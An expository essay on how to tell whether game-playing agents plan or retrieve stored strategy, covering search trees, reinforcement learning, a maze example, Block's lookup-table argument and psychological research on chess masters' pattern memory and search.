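# Telling planning from memorized strategy in game-playing AI agents

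## What it means to plan and what it means to retrieve

A game-playing agent is a computer program that takes in the state of a game and picks an action. The strongest ones beat every human at chess and Go, and people often say that such a program saw a trap or had a plan. Sometimes that is close to literally true, because a program may generate possible continuations, work out where each one leads and pick the best. But it may also match the position to something stored during training and produce the stored answer without working anything out. Many programs do some of each. The moves can be the same in every case, so winning, however often, doesn't show how the agent found them.

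When conditions change, an agent that plans by working out consequences can handle situations it wasn't prepared for, as long as it understands the rules correctly. An agent that retrieves stored answers is limited to the situations those answers were stored for and similar ones.

### Trees, networks and values

A game tree starts from the present position. Every legal move is a branch leading to a new position, every reply is a branch from there, and so on until the game ends. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, the mathematician Claude Shannon (1950) described how a machine could in principle follow every line to the end, label the final positions as wins, draws and losses, and work backward to the best first move. But a typical chess position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities, and forty moves by each side give 10¹²⁰ lines.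 At one line per microsecond, the machine would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move.

So Shannon proposed stopping the calculation early and scoring the positions reached. The score counts a queen as 9, a rook as 5, a bishop or knight as 3 and a pawn as 1, with small corrections for weak pawns and for mobility. A procedure called minimax then uses these scores to choose a move. In Shannon's illustration, White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each. Black will choose the reply that is worst for White, so each White move is worth the lowest score among its three replies. The three moves are therefore worth +1, −7 and −6, and White plays the one worth +1.

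Most modern programs use a neural network instead of the handwritten score. A policy network takes a game state and gives a probability for each possible action. A value estimate predicts the game's outcome from a given state, and often comes from the same network. A forward pass is one run of a network from input to output. The policy network of Leela Chess Zero, a top chess engine, has 15 layers and 109 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It can play chess by itself, using one forward pass per position and choosing the most probable move. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network on its own in this way.

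The complete Leela engine combines the network with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many continuations from the current position. Each simulation favors moves that the network rates highly or that have scored well so far, but still tries less-explored moves sometimes. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network estimates its value, and the program includes that estimate in the average score of each move along the path. After enough simulations, the engine plays the move that they favor.

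Many of these networks learn by reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts, receives rewards and adjusts itself to collect more of them. A model-based agent has a model of its environment, meaning some way to predict the next state and reward for any action. Programmers may supply the model, as they did with the rules of chess for DeepMind's AlphaZero, or the agent may learn it, as DeepMind's MuZero does. A model-free agent has no explicit model. It might instead keep a running estimate V(s) of the long-run reward to expect from each state s, and correct it after every step:

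V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, α sets the size of the correction, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Using these estimates takes little computation, because the agent only looks them up. But they are inflexible, as Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017) explain in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*. When something changes far from s, V(s) stays wrong until the agent has traveled from s to the change and learned from the trip.

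Whether an agent is model-based or model-free is a reasonable first guide to whether it plans or retrieves, but these labels only describe what the designers built in. A network may also learn something during training that nobody built in.

### Three conditions for planning

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans inside a model-free agent, so they needed a definition that didn't decide in advance whether such an agent could plan. They define a plan as a sequence of potential future actions. To count as planning, an agent must form plans and evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and the plans must influence what it does.

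Each condition rules out some agents. An agent that generated sequences of moves at random, without predicting where they led, would not be evaluating anything. A network might also carry a good plan in its activations (the numbers passing through it during a forward pass) but choose its move in some other way. That agent isn't planning in the required sense, because the plan doesn't affect its move. This is a real possibility, since networks can carry information that never affects their output.

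This definition of planning is close to older ones. Classical AI treats planning as a search for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, and neuroscientists describe it as selecting actions by how desirable their outcomes are. Unlike the usual reinforcement-learning definition, the one Bush and colleagues use does not require an explicit world model. The agent must predict the consequences of its actions, but the definition does not specify how.

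"Planning," without further qualification, also refers only to planning at the time of decision. This excludes background planning, in which an agent uses a model during training to improve its stored policy and then acts from that policy. If background planning counted, asking whether an agent plans or retrieves would be nearly meaningless, since even a table of stored answers would qualify as planning if a planner had once filled it in.

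Look-ahead means using representations of future moves to choose the present one, even if they cover only a single line of play. It can occur without planning. For example, a network might represent the likely next two moves and use them to choose its current move without assessing whether they lead to a good position. Search is look-ahead that generates and compares several lines. A strategy library is a set of learned patterns linking situations to actions, which the agent uses without working out the consequences afresh.

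Agents fall on a range between a literal lookup table and an exhaustive search tree. The lookup table, which Shannon called a "dictionary", lists the correct move for every possible position. The exhaustive tree follows every line of play to its end. Nobody has built either for the whole of chess. Pattern libraries are near the dictionary end, with each entry serving many positions. Amortized planning is further along. Engineers train a network to reproduce the results of search so that it can answer without searching, as in the "searchless" chess networks. Guided searches such as AlphaZero's are closer still to the exhaustive tree, and they use learned patterns to determine which branches get the computing time.

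Amortized planning, in which a network is trained on the results of search, is hard to classify as planning or retrieval because the training method doesn't reveal what the network learned to do. It could have learned a very large set of patterns, a compact search procedure, or some mixture of the two.

### A ring of seven rooms

A small maze illustrates the differences. Seven rooms form a ring in the order S, A, B, C, D, E, F, with a door between each pair of neighboring rooms. The agent starts in S, and the reward is in C. The route through A and B takes three steps, while the route through F, E and D takes four.

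Three agents have learned this maze. The simplest stores a table with one action per room: in S go to A, in A go to B, in B go to C. The one that does the most computation is a breadth-first planner. It stores a map of which rooms adjoin which, and before moving it lists every room one step away, then every room two steps away, and so on until it reaches the reward. Then it takes the first step of the route it found.

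Between them is an agent with a successor representation, a store of predictions about which states follow which. For every pair of rooms it holds a number M(s, s′), the expected count of visits to s′ after starting in s, where a visit t steps ahead counts only γᵗ. The value of a room is then a weighted sum of rewards:

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′)

Suppose the agent learned M by moving around the ring at random, and γ is one half. Then the value of M for any two rooms depends only on how many doors separate them. The value is 82/71 for a room with itself, 22/71 at one door's distance, 6/71 at two and 2/71 at three. From S, the agent compares the two neighboring rooms. Room A is two doors from the reward and scores 6/71, about 0.085. Room F is three doors away and scores 2/71, about 0.028. The agent correctly steps into A.

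Next, we move the reward to D. We place each agent in D a few times so that it collects the reward there, but we don't let it walk there from S. The table still sends its agent to A. The successor representation now favors F, because its predictions M are as good as before and only R has changed. The scores swap, so F is worth 6/71 and A 2/71. The planner finds D through F.

Now suppose the reward is back in C and the door between B and C is shut. Each agent is placed in B, where it finds the door shut. The right first step from S is now F, which leads the long way round. The table is wrong again, and this time the successor representation is wrong too. The experience in B corrects its predictions for B, but its predictions for A still include visits to C through the shut door. A scores 6/71 and F scores 2/71, so the agent heads toward the shut door. The planner deletes the connection between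 B and C from its map, runs the same procedure and goes to F.

| Agent | First step after the reward moves to D | First step after door B–C shuts |
|---|---|---|
| Stored action table | A (wrong) | A (wrong) |
| Successor representation | F (right) | A (wrong) |
| Breadth-first planner | F (right) | F (right) |

Russek and colleagues simulated both kinds of change in larger grid mazes modeled on Edward Tolman's experiments with rats, and found this pattern. They stress that when an algorithm failed one of their tests, no setting of its parameters would make it pass without further experience.

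The successor representation, however, depends on how the agent behaved while it was learning. If the agent had always walked straight from S to C and stopped, its predictions would contain almost nothing about D, and it too would have failed when the reward moved. An agent that plans can also fail if its map is wrong. If it had no chance to discover that the door was shut, it would walk up to the door like the others.

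The successor representation does not meet all three conditions for planning. It predicts consequences and uses those predictions to choose, but it never forms a sequence of actions, and its predictions are averaged over the agent's past behavior. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, a 2026 review by Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, places it at one end of a continuum, where a single step of computation covers the whole future. At the other end, the agent simulates one transition at a time. The successor representation would still pass a planning test that only moves rewards.

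But a bigger table would pass both tests. It would have an entry for each combination of the agent's room, the reward's location and which door, if any, is shut, which makes 7 × 7 × 8 = 392 entries. We could fill it by running the planner once on every case and recording its first step. The table would then make exactly the planner's moves with no further use of the planner, so no experiment confined to one reward and at most one shut door could tell the two apart. Distinguishing them requires a change that the table's entries don't cover, such as a new passage from F straight to C. Once the passage is on its map, the planner sends the agent to F, but the table still sends it to A.

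So this kind of test separates agents only relative to their training. Anyone who calls a test "out-of-distribution", meaning unlike anything the agent trained on, therefore also needs to specify how it differs. The maze with the new passage, for example, has the same rooms and rewards as in training, and only the connections are new.

This problem has come up in psychology and neuroscience laboratories, where researchers often use a "two-step task". The subject picks one of two actions. Each action usually leads to its own second state but occasionally to the other action's state, and the chance of reward in each state changes over time. Suppose a subject picks the first action, reaches the second action's usual state through a rare transition, and gets a reward there. A subject with a model of the task should now switch to the second action, because it usually leads to that state. Researchers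 have taken such switching as a sign of model-based choice.

Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, simulated an agent that learns fixed rules by model-free trial and error, such as "reward in this state, so choose that action next". The agent switches in the right places, and the standard analyses classify it as model-based. It also collects more reward than simpler model-free agents do, so a subject with long training has both the incentive and the evidence to acquire such a habit. Their concern was mainly with overtrained animals, but a game-playing network trained on millions of games seems at least as likely to learn habits that look like planning.

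### Two senses of long horizon

People often cite moves with distant payoffs as evidence of planning. This runs together two things that can come apart completely.

A chess player who has memorized the Exchange Variation of the Spanish Opening gives up a bishop for a knight on the fourth move. The exchange doubles Black's pawns, which may not matter until an endgame forty moves later. The player can make the move from memory, without computing any of this at the board. Endgame tables are a more extreme case. Computers have worked out the result of every chess position with seven pieces or fewer, and the longest forced checkmate among them takes 549 moves. A program can play it perfectly by looking up one entry at a time.

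Those moves belong to strategies with a very long horizon, and the computation behind them at the time of play has no depth whatever. Planning depth is the number of half-moves ahead that the agent's present decision takes into account, where a half-move is one move by one player. For the book move and the table entry it is zero. Somebody else did the work, earlier. (The unit causes trouble. Jenner and colleagues write "move" for a half-move, as papers on chess networks commonly do, while Shannon's "two-move" strategy covers two moves by each side, which is four half-moves.)

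Value estimates make it even harder to tell planning from retrieval. A network trained on the results of finished games gives one number that reflects outcomes dozens of moves away, without working through any sequence of moves that leads to them. A program that searches four half-moves ahead and applies such an estimate at the end has a planning depth of four, but its choices may still bring an advantage at move sixty. The distance between a sacrifice and its reward therefore measures how far the strategy reaches, but is poor evidence of how far ahead the agent computed.

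### Block's lookup table and the reply from size

The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, published in 1981, pushed the lookup table as far as it will go. The target was the idea behind the Turing test, in which a judge converses by teletype with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. The argument runs as follows:

1. On the view under attack, intelligence is the capacity to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks, whatever they may be.
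2. The number of conversations that people can type in an hour is finite. So the set of sensible ones is finite too, and a big enough team could in principle write it all down.
3. A very simple machine could use the list. The judge types sentence A. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. The judge types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B, C, and so on.
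4. This machine has the capacity described in the first premise.
5. It isn't intelligent. Block credits it with "the intelligence of a toaster", and puts any wit in its answers down to the programmers.

It follows that the capacity isn't enough for intelligence, and that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on what produces it.

The argument depends most on its fifth premise, which Block supports with a chess story. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, with Black against one and White against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board. The brilliant moves are no evidence that Jones is brilliant. Block also answers the objection that, by this standard, every machine's intelligence belongs to its makers. He argues that a machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems would have intelligence of its own, whereas somebody thought of each of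 the list machine's replies and put it in. The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami disagrees with Block in *Behaviorism and psychologism* and locates the machine's lack of intelligence in its linguistic behavior rather than in its processes. That reply seems harder to apply to chess, where a complete table would play the same games as the planner that filled it in.

Applied to planning rather than intelligence, Block's conclusion follows almost immediately from the definition, which includes forming and evaluating plans. An agent that does neither isn't planning, however well it plays. The remaining question is whether a table could plausibly explain any actual agent's play. The obvious objection is that the table would be absurdly large.

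Block considers the objection that a memorizing machine could not be built, since on a rough count an hour's conversation allows 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, more than there are particles in the universe. He answers that the argument needs only a logically possible machine, because its target is a claim about the concept of intelligence. *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), by the computer scientist Stuart Shieber, calculates how much information space-time can hold and how fast it can travel. Shieber's later summary, *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), concludes that a memorizing machine could pass a test of a few seconds at most. This physical limit leaves Block's point about the concept intact, but it lets anyone who wants to know what a particular machine is doing rule out a full lookup table.

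The same goes for chess. Shannon put the number of possible positions at roughly 10⁴³. Tromp's *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44* gives a newer, higher estimate, based on sampling two million positions at random and determining which were legal. Leela's policy network has 109 million parameters. At 32 bits each, the network holds about 3.5 billion bits. Picking one move out of 30 takes about 5 bits, so the network could store about 700 million separate answers, even if it used no bits to record which position each answer belongs to. That covers about one in 10³⁴ of the positions in Shannon's estimate. With 30 moves available each turn, a table of that size covering every continuation would be full six half-moves into the game.

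This arithmetic doesn't prove that the network is planning, because it only rules out a table whose entries are unrelated, and chess positions have a lot in common. In one familiar pattern, the enemy king stands on its back rank behind its own unmoved pawns, nothing guards that rank, and a rook can reach it. The stored answer is to move the rook there, with checkmate. The pattern leaves most of the board unspecified, so one entry serves for every arrangement of the rest that keeps those conditions in place. A pattern that turned up in only one position in a million would still cover 10³⁷ of them. Block recognized the same possibility for conversation and suggested a hybrid machine, much closer to a strategy library than to a dictionary, with a modest number of stored trees plus a bag of tricks.

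A library like this fits easily into 109 million parameters, and unlike a dictionary with missing entries, it would handle positions that no one has ever played. Good play in new positions is therefore weaker evidence of planning than it sounds. The library's weakness is that its patterns have exceptions. Shannon lists maxims such as putting rooks on open files and avoiding isolated pawns, then remarks that probably any such principle has counterexamples. When a stored pattern fits the position but its usual consequences don't follow, an agent that only retrieves will go wrong, while an agent that works out the consequences may notice the problem. Psychologists were looking for stored patterns of this kind, which they call chunks, in human chess masters long before anyone could look for them in a network.

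## How chess masters store patterns in chunks and templates

In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot tested chess players' memory. He showed them a position from an unfamiliar master game for 2 to 15 seconds, then asked them to set it up again on another board. A grandmaster put 93% of the pieces on the right squares after looking for at most five seconds, while the weakest player, a good amateur, managed barely half. *Expert Memory* (Gobet, 1998) discusses this result alongside de Groot's other main finding. When asked to choose a move, masters looked about as far ahead as weaker players and examined about as many positions, but they found good moves sooner.

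Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, tested whether the recall result might only mean that grandmasters have excellent memories. A master, a class A player (a strong amateur) and a beginner each looked for five seconds at middle-game positions with about 25 pieces. The master replaced about 16 pieces correctly, the class A player eight and the beginner four. Chase and Simon also rearranged the pieces from real positions at random. On these boards the master did no better than the others, and all three did worse than the beginner had done on real positions.

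The master's short-term memory seems to hold only a handful of items, as everyone's does, but each item covers several pieces. Someone who recalls 20 pieces with room for five items must be fitting about four pieces into each. These items are called chunks, familiar groups of pieces that the player has stored in long-term memory and recognizes as single units. Chunks are usually parts of positions rather than whole ones. In a follow-up test, the master recognized four of nine positions within a second but recalled those four hardly better than the other five (83% against 79%).

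### Finding the chunks

Chase and Simon used pauses to identify chunks, because players recognize chunks too fast to observe themselves doing it. In one task, the position stayed in view while the player copied it onto a second board, glancing back as often as necessary. Chase and Simon assumed that the player picked up one chunk with each glance. Pieces from the same glance usually went down within two seconds of each other, while a gap that included a new glance lasted about three seconds on average. The recall task has no glances to count, so there they treated a gap of more than two seconds as the start of a new chunk.

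Using pauses to separate chunks would be arbitrary without an independent check, so Chase and Simon looked at how each pair of pieces placed in succession was related. They noted whether one piece attacked or defended the other, whether the two stood on adjacent squares, and whether they shared a color or a type. If players picked pieces at random, 32% of pairs would have none of these relations. In the recall task, the figure was 26% for pairs separated by a long pause, which is close to chance, and 3% for pairs separated by a short one. Pawns standing side by side made up 22% of the quick pairs, compared with 1% expected by chance. The mix of relations within chunks was also nearly the same in copying and in recall, with a correlation of 0.89. These results are decent evidence that the pauses mark real boundaries between chunks.

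More than three-quarters of the master's chunks were ordinary patterns: pawn chains, castled kings with the pawns around them, or clusters of pieces of one color, such as two rooks protecting each other.

Nobody has counted how many such patterns a master knows. Simon and Kevin Gilmartin built MAPP, a program that stored chunks and did better on the recall test than a class A player but worse than a master. Extrapolating from its results, they estimated that a top player needs between 10,000 and 100,000 chunks, and later writers often quote 50,000. The estimate depends heavily on what counts as the same pattern. The psychologist Dennis Holding, who favored a rival theory, argued that 2,500 would be enough if one chunk covered a pattern wherever it stood on the board. But Gobet and Simon (1998) point out in *Expert Chess Memory* that players recall positions less well when an experimenter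 has mirrored them or shifted the pieces. So players seem to store patterns together with their squares. Even the highest estimate, 100,000, is far too small for a dictionary of whole positions.

### From a pattern to a move

Chunking theory, which Chase and Simon built on these results, also explains how a stored pattern could produce a move. What the player sees on part of the board passes through a discrimination net, a branching series of tests for particular features. One test might be whether a White king is on g1 and, if so, the next might be whether a pawn is on g2. (The letter gives the column, from a on White's left to h on the right, and the number gives the row, counting from White's side.) Each test takes about 10 milliseconds, and the last one leads to a chunk in long-term memory.

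Short-term memory then holds a pointer to the chunk, which works like a label, while the pieces themselves stay in long-term memory. It can hold about seven pointers. The chunk may also be linked to possible moves, so that recognizing the pattern brings a move to mind. According to chunking theory, masters who say they "saw" the right move are describing this recognition more or less literally.

The theory includes a way of looking ahead as well as a library of stored strategy. The player makes the suggested move in the mind's eye, an internal picture of the board, and recognizes new patterns in the changed picture. Those patterns suggest further moves, and the cycle repeats. Stopping at the first suggestion is retrieval, but a player who chooses by judging where the suggestions lead is planning, even if patterns supplied every move along the way.

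### What chunks could not explain

*Pattern recognition makes search possible*, a reply to Holding, defends chunking theory but accepts the criticism that the original theory underestimated the speed of long-term storage and the size of chunks.

The first problem came from experiments with distractions. In the original theory, learning a new chunk takes about eight seconds, so a player who sees a position for five seconds can hold it only in short-term memory, and a distraction should erase it. In 1976 Neil Charness made players wait 30 seconds before recall, sometimes with another task to do. Their performance fell by only 6 to 8%, and even finding the best move in a different chess position did not significantly harm recall. Other experimenters showed several positions in a row before asking players to reconstruct any of them. Players could reconstruct about four or five boards with reasonable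 accuracy, which is hard to do with only seven small chunks in short-term memory. Gobet also describes a player whom he and Simon trained to use a mnemonic (*Templates in chess memory*, 1996). This player reconstructed up to nine boards and put as many as 160 pieces on the right squares.

The chunks were too small partly because of how Chase and Simon ran their test. Their players picked up real pieces, often several at once, so hand size may have limited chunk size. Their master was also out of practice. Gobet and Simon repeated both tasks with 26 players who placed pieces one at a time with a computer mouse. The results supported the two-second boundary. After a correction for mouse movements, 79.5% of the gaps within a glance were shorter than two seconds, compared with 1.1% of the gaps between glances. But the masters' largest chunks in the recall task averaged about 17 pieces, while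 the 1973 master's largest chunk in a position was typically five.

If everyone's short-term memory has the same capacity, masters should recall larger chunks than weaker players, but not more of them. The 1973 master recalled more chunks as well, which conflicted with this prediction. In the new experiment, the number of chunks recalled by masters and class A players differed by less than one, resolving the conflict.

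Chunks of 17 pieces rarely recur exactly, however, so a player would need an enormous stock of them to find a match in most games. Gobet and Simon proposed templates to solve this. A template has a core, a large chunk whose pieces stay the same, and slots for whatever varies from game to game. A slot can hold the square of a piece, a smaller chunk, or something more abstract such as a plan. Templates take years of practice to build, but a player can fill a slot in about a second or less. This deals with both problems, because the core recurs often enough to be worth storing and the new details go straight into long-term memory.

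### A template with its slots filled

One position that Gobet and Simon gave their players to copy contains an isolated queen's pawn. White has a pawn on d4 and no pawns on the neighboring files, so no other pawn can defend it. This structure arises from several openings, and masters know it well.

A master might store 14 of the 26 pieces as the core: the White king on g1, knight on f3 and pawns on a2, b2, d4, f2, g2 and h2, and the Black king on g8, knight on f6 and pawns on a7, e6, f7 and g7. The other 12 pieces would go into slots. This division is only plausible, because nobody has measured this template in a player.

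| Slot | Contents in this position |
|---|---|
| White queen | d3 |
| White bishops | b3 and d2 |
| White rooks | c1 and e1 |
| Black queen | b8 |
| Black rooks | a8 and d8 |
| Small chunk on Black's queenside | bishop on b7, pawn on b6 |
| Black's other bishop | d6 |
| Black's h-pawn | h6 |

The template also gives access to the usual plans. Black wants a knight on d5, directly in front of the isolated pawn, where no White pawn can drive it away. White often wants a knight on e5, where the d4 pawn protects it. So if it is White's turn, the obvious move to consider is the knight from f3 to e5.

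Here that move is a blunder. Black's bishop on d6 takes the knight. If White recaptures with the d4 pawn, the d-file opens and Black's rook on d8 takes the White queen on d3. If White recaptures with the rook instead, Black's queen takes the rook. The d4 pawn can then take Black's queen, but this also opens the d-file, so Black's rook takes White's queen and White ends up about a rook behind. Finding the first of these lines takes four half-moves of look-ahead. The template's slots already contain the squares of the queen and the rook, but a player who just follows the usual plan never works out the consequences.

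### Programs that recall and look ahead

A computer program called CHREST implements template theory. *A computer model of chess memory* (Gobet, 1993) used an early version to simulate recall of real and random positions, mirrored positions, and several boards shown in succession.

CHREST learns by moving a simulated eye over positions from master games and growing a discrimination net from the groups of pieces it finds. Gobet and Waters trained the version in *The Role of Constraints in Expert Memory* on about 50,000 positions. A chunk acquires a slot when it has at least five elements and more than three of the nodes below it in the net share a square, a type of piece or a smaller chunk. In the recall test, the program has five simulated seconds per position and can hold three pointers in short-term memory. Filling a slot takes a quarter of a second, but learning a new chunk takes too long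 to happen during the test.

CHREST's recall improves steadily as its net grows. *Expertise Effects in Memory Recall* (Simon and Gobet, 2000) reports that with 300,000 nodes CHREST recalls 85% of the pieces, compared with about 90% for human masters. Its mechanisms are therefore enough to produce nearly master-level recall. But the net is at least three times the size of the store that Simon and Gilmartin estimated, so the match is weaker evidence about human memory.

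Gobet and Jackson (2001, *In Search of Templates*) trained two people who knew almost nothing about chess to memorize positions over fifteen sessions. As template theory predicts, their recall and chunk size followed power functions, rising quickly at first and then more slowly.

Recalling positions doesn't guarantee good play, though. A related program, CHUMP, learned to associate patterns with moves and played by recognition alone. Simon and Gobet say it played weakly because it did not search, even though search had always been part of the theory.

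*A pattern-recognition theory of search in expert problem solving*, which presents Gobet's SEARCH model, gives three ways templates could help a player look ahead. The player can store information in long-term memory quickly while exploring a line. The player can also search among templates as well as moves, thinking in terms of one type of position leading to another. Finally, templates can make up for information lost from the mind's eye, where the image of the board decays and suffers interference. According to the theory, stronger players should look somewhat further ahead because they know more patterns, which accounts for the slight difference in average search depth that experimenters have found.

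### The dispute over random boards

Chunking theory implies that masters should keep a small advantage even on random boards. A random arrangement will contain a few familiar groups by chance, and a player who knows more groups will spot more of them. Chase and Simon didn't find this advantage, but they had only three players. Gobet and Simon reviewed about a dozen experiments in the 1990s and found that masters placed an average of 5.5 pieces correctly, compared with 2.6 for the weakest players. Most of the experiments had been too small to detect the difference reliably.

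In 1998, Kim Vicente and JoAnne Wang proposed another explanation of expert recall, the constraint attunement hypothesis. They argued that experts have an advantage when the material obeys constraints relevant to the goals of the activity and the experts attend to those constraints. In chess, these range from which pieces can be on the board and how they move to tactics and strategy. The more constraints the material obeys, the larger the experts' advantage can be, and with completely random material they should have none.

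Vicente and Wang also noticed a flaw in the usual random boards. Experimenters had put the pieces on random squares but kept the set of pieces from a master game, so a master could still expect one king on each side and, quite often, one queen. Vicente and Wang proposed choosing the pieces at random too. Template theory predicted that masters would keep a small advantage even on these boards, while their hypothesis predicted that the advantage would vanish.

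Gobet and Waters ran the experiment with 36 players, from grandmasters to weak club players. One of their boards had three Black knights and three White bishops. Grandmasters recalled 14.8% of the pieces on such boards, masters and experts 16.3%, and the two groups of club players 13.7% and 12.0%. After allowing for age and general visual memory, Gobet and Waters estimated that a grandmaster would place about 1.25 more pieces correctly than an average club player. CHREST had predicted about 1.5. The stronger players weren't more motivated or better at using the mouse, and they didn't make noticeably more wrong guesses.

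This is evidence against Vicente and Wang's prediction, but the effect is small, and the grandmasters did slightly worse than the group below them. CHREST also clearly failed on boards where only a third of the pieces were random, recalling 53% at grandmaster level while the real grandmasters recalled 28%. Gobet and Waters suspect that some players concentrated on one part of the board instead of trying to memorize all of it. Still, skill made about as much difference on the fully random boards as on the older kind, so the leftover set of pieces can't explain much of the masters' advantage on the older kind.

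Part of the dispute is about what a theory of memory should do. Vicente and Wang object that chess players don't train to recall positions, and that existing theories of memory couldn't explain skill at such a contrived task. Simon and Gobet reply that players learn patterns in order to play and then reuse them in the test. They also complain that the rival hypothesis, which attributes better recall to attunement to the game's constraints, predicts only who will do better, not by how much or how viewing time matters. That complaint is fair, but the two ideas are compatible, because players could become attuned to those constraints by learning many chunks.

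*Knowledge is still power*, from the Psychonomic Society, describes a more recent objection from David Lane and Yu-Hsuan Chang. They argue that experts' recall depends on strategic knowledge as well as familiar patterns, even when that knowledge applies to boards that don't look alike. Template theory can partly explain this, because templates can hold plans as well as pieces. But if the useful knowledge often comes without a recurring arrangement of pieces, stored arrangements are only part of what a master knows.

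### What to expect from a player who relies on patterns

A player who relies on stored patterns should choose moves quickly, because recognition takes very little time. Masters can recall about 70% of the pieces in a real position after seeing it for one second. Psychologists therefore test the theory by restricting thinking time. Such a player should also depend on familiar structure. In Gobet and Simon's experiment with 26 players, masters recalled 92% of the pieces in real positions but only 19% in random ones.

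If the player does search, the search should be selective, because patterns bring only a few moves to mind. Gobet (1998) tested this in *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited* with 48 players, from class B amateurs to international masters, who thought aloud while analysing one of de Groot's positions. Masters considered 3.2 different first moves on average and class A players 6.5. Both groups examined almost the same number of positions (58 and 57), so masters spread about the same amount of search over half as many candidates. But selectivity didn't rise steadily with skill, since class B players considered only 4.8 first moves. Masters also decided faster, in about 11 minutes compared with 17 for everyone else, but players varied so much that this difference could be due to chance.

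The masters also looked further ahead, averaging 5.0 half-moves against 2.9 for class B players. A theory based only on pattern recognition doesn't predict a large difference in depth. Either templates make deeper search easier, as in the SEARCH model, or something largely unrelated to their stored patterns also makes masters better at searching.

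## How researchers separate search from recognition in human players

Researchers can't observe planning directly, and people who think aloud leave out recognition because it happens too quickly for them to notice. Researchers therefore mostly infer planning from the choices people make, as Kuperwajs and colleagues explain in their 2026 review.

### Less time to think

Recognition is much faster than searching through lines of play, so sharply cutting thinking time should mainly impair search. Masters should therefore play much worse in a hurry if their strength comes mainly from search, but almost as well as usual if it comes mainly from recognition.

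Gobet and Simon (1996), in *The Roles of recognition processes and look-ahead search*, applied this reasoning to world champion Garry Kasparov's simultaneous matches against national teams. Kasparov faced four to eight opponents at once, so he had much less time than usual for each move. Gobet and Simon measured his playing strength in Elo ratings, which are calculated from game results, and found it only slightly below the level of normal tournament games. They concluded that recognition plays a much larger part in top-level chess than looking ahead.

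They didn't say how much the results varied from match to match. Gobet (2003), in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, later reported the variation, with four more matches included. Kasparov's median performance rating was 2682, and the middle half of the results covered a range of about 204 points. That is a wide range, since a player with a 200-point advantage is expected to score about 76%. A handful of matches that vary this much can't be used to measure a small loss of strength very precisely.

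Burns (2004), in *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, studied many more players in blitz chess, where each player has five minutes for the whole game, less than 5% of the normal time. In three samples of blitz tournaments, blitz results accounted for up to 81% of the variance in players' ratings, a correlation of 0.9.

This is an impressive correlation, but it doesn't measure how much search contributes to anyone's play. Suppose that losing the time to search made every player exactly 300 points weaker. Blitz results would then predict ratings perfectly, even though search was worth 300 points to everybody. Practice also probably improves both search and recognition, so a test of one would predict results that depend on the other. Burns also predicted that fast play would narrow the gaps between players, though less so among stronger players, and the data supported this too.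 This second result suggests that search does account for some of the difference in skill. (Hurried players also make more careless mistakes, which could narrow the gaps in the same way.)

Blitz doesn't eliminate search. Chang and Lane (2018), in *It Takes More Than Practice and Experience to Become a Chess Master*, describe their earlier finding that blitz players make most moves very quickly but spend considerable time on the key ones. They think Kasparov probably did the same. They also found that stronger players calculated more and better than weaker ones. If so, a strong player's good results in blitz could come partly from better use of the little search that remains.

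### Counting grandmasters' blunders

In 2003 Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst compared how the same grandmasters played at different speeds. They used six years of games from a tournament in Monaco where each pair of players met twice, once in a rapid game and once in a blindfold game. Blindfold players saw only an empty board on a screen. Rapid games allowed less than 30 seconds per move on average, and blindfold games were about as fast. They added classical games between the same players, at about three minutes per move. They then used a chess program to flag as a blunder any move at least 1.5 pawns worse than the program's own choice.

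Chabris and Hearst found 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves in classical games, 6.85 in rapid games and 7.63 in blindfold games, according to Gobet. Classical games had significantly fewer blunders than the other two kinds, even when Chabris and Hearst counted only larger errors. They took this as evidence that search matters more than Gobet and Simon had allowed.

Gobet replied that the numbers fit recognition at least as well as search. Thinking time fell more than sixfold between classical and rapid games, but blunders rose by only 36.5%. Gobet argued that if search were the key to expert play, and players examined positions in proportion to their time, blunders should have risen more.

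But a player who relied entirely on search might also lose fairly little from having less time, because the number of positions to examine grows exponentially with depth. If the player considers three moves in every position, each additional half-move triples that number, so a sixfold cut in time reduces the search depth by only about 1.6 half-moves. Whether that should produce 36% more blunders or 200% more depends on how often the last one or two half-moves of search reveal a blunder, which nobody had measured.

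Gobet's other objections are stronger. Neither side had predicted how many extra blunders to expect, and nobody had counted weaker players' blunders for comparison. The program caught only gross tactical mistakes, although top players probably lose more games through accumulated small errors. The statistical test treated moves as independent, but one blunder can lead to another, and a few players may have made most of them. Extra time also lets a player recognize more patterns as well as look further ahead, as Chabris and Hearst acknowledged, so even an exact measurement of the harm from time pressure wouldn't show how much of it came from reduced search.

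In the blindfold games, players could not see the board but had about the same thinking time. Chabris and Hearst found no reliable difference between blindfold and rapid play, and suggested that visualization might be a neglected link between recognizing patterns and choosing moves. Jeremic, Vukmirovic and Radojicic (2010), in *Does Playing Blindfold Chess Reduce the Quality of Game*, analyzed the same games with a stronger program and then repeated the analysis on games from 2002 to 2007.

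| Games and analysis | Blunders per 1,000 moves, rapid | Blunders per 1,000 moves, blindfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1993–1998, Chabris and Hearst | 6.85 | 7.63 |
| 1993–1998, Jeremic and colleagues | 7.21 | 9.02 |
| 2002–2007, Jeremic and colleagues | 5.84 | 8.42 |

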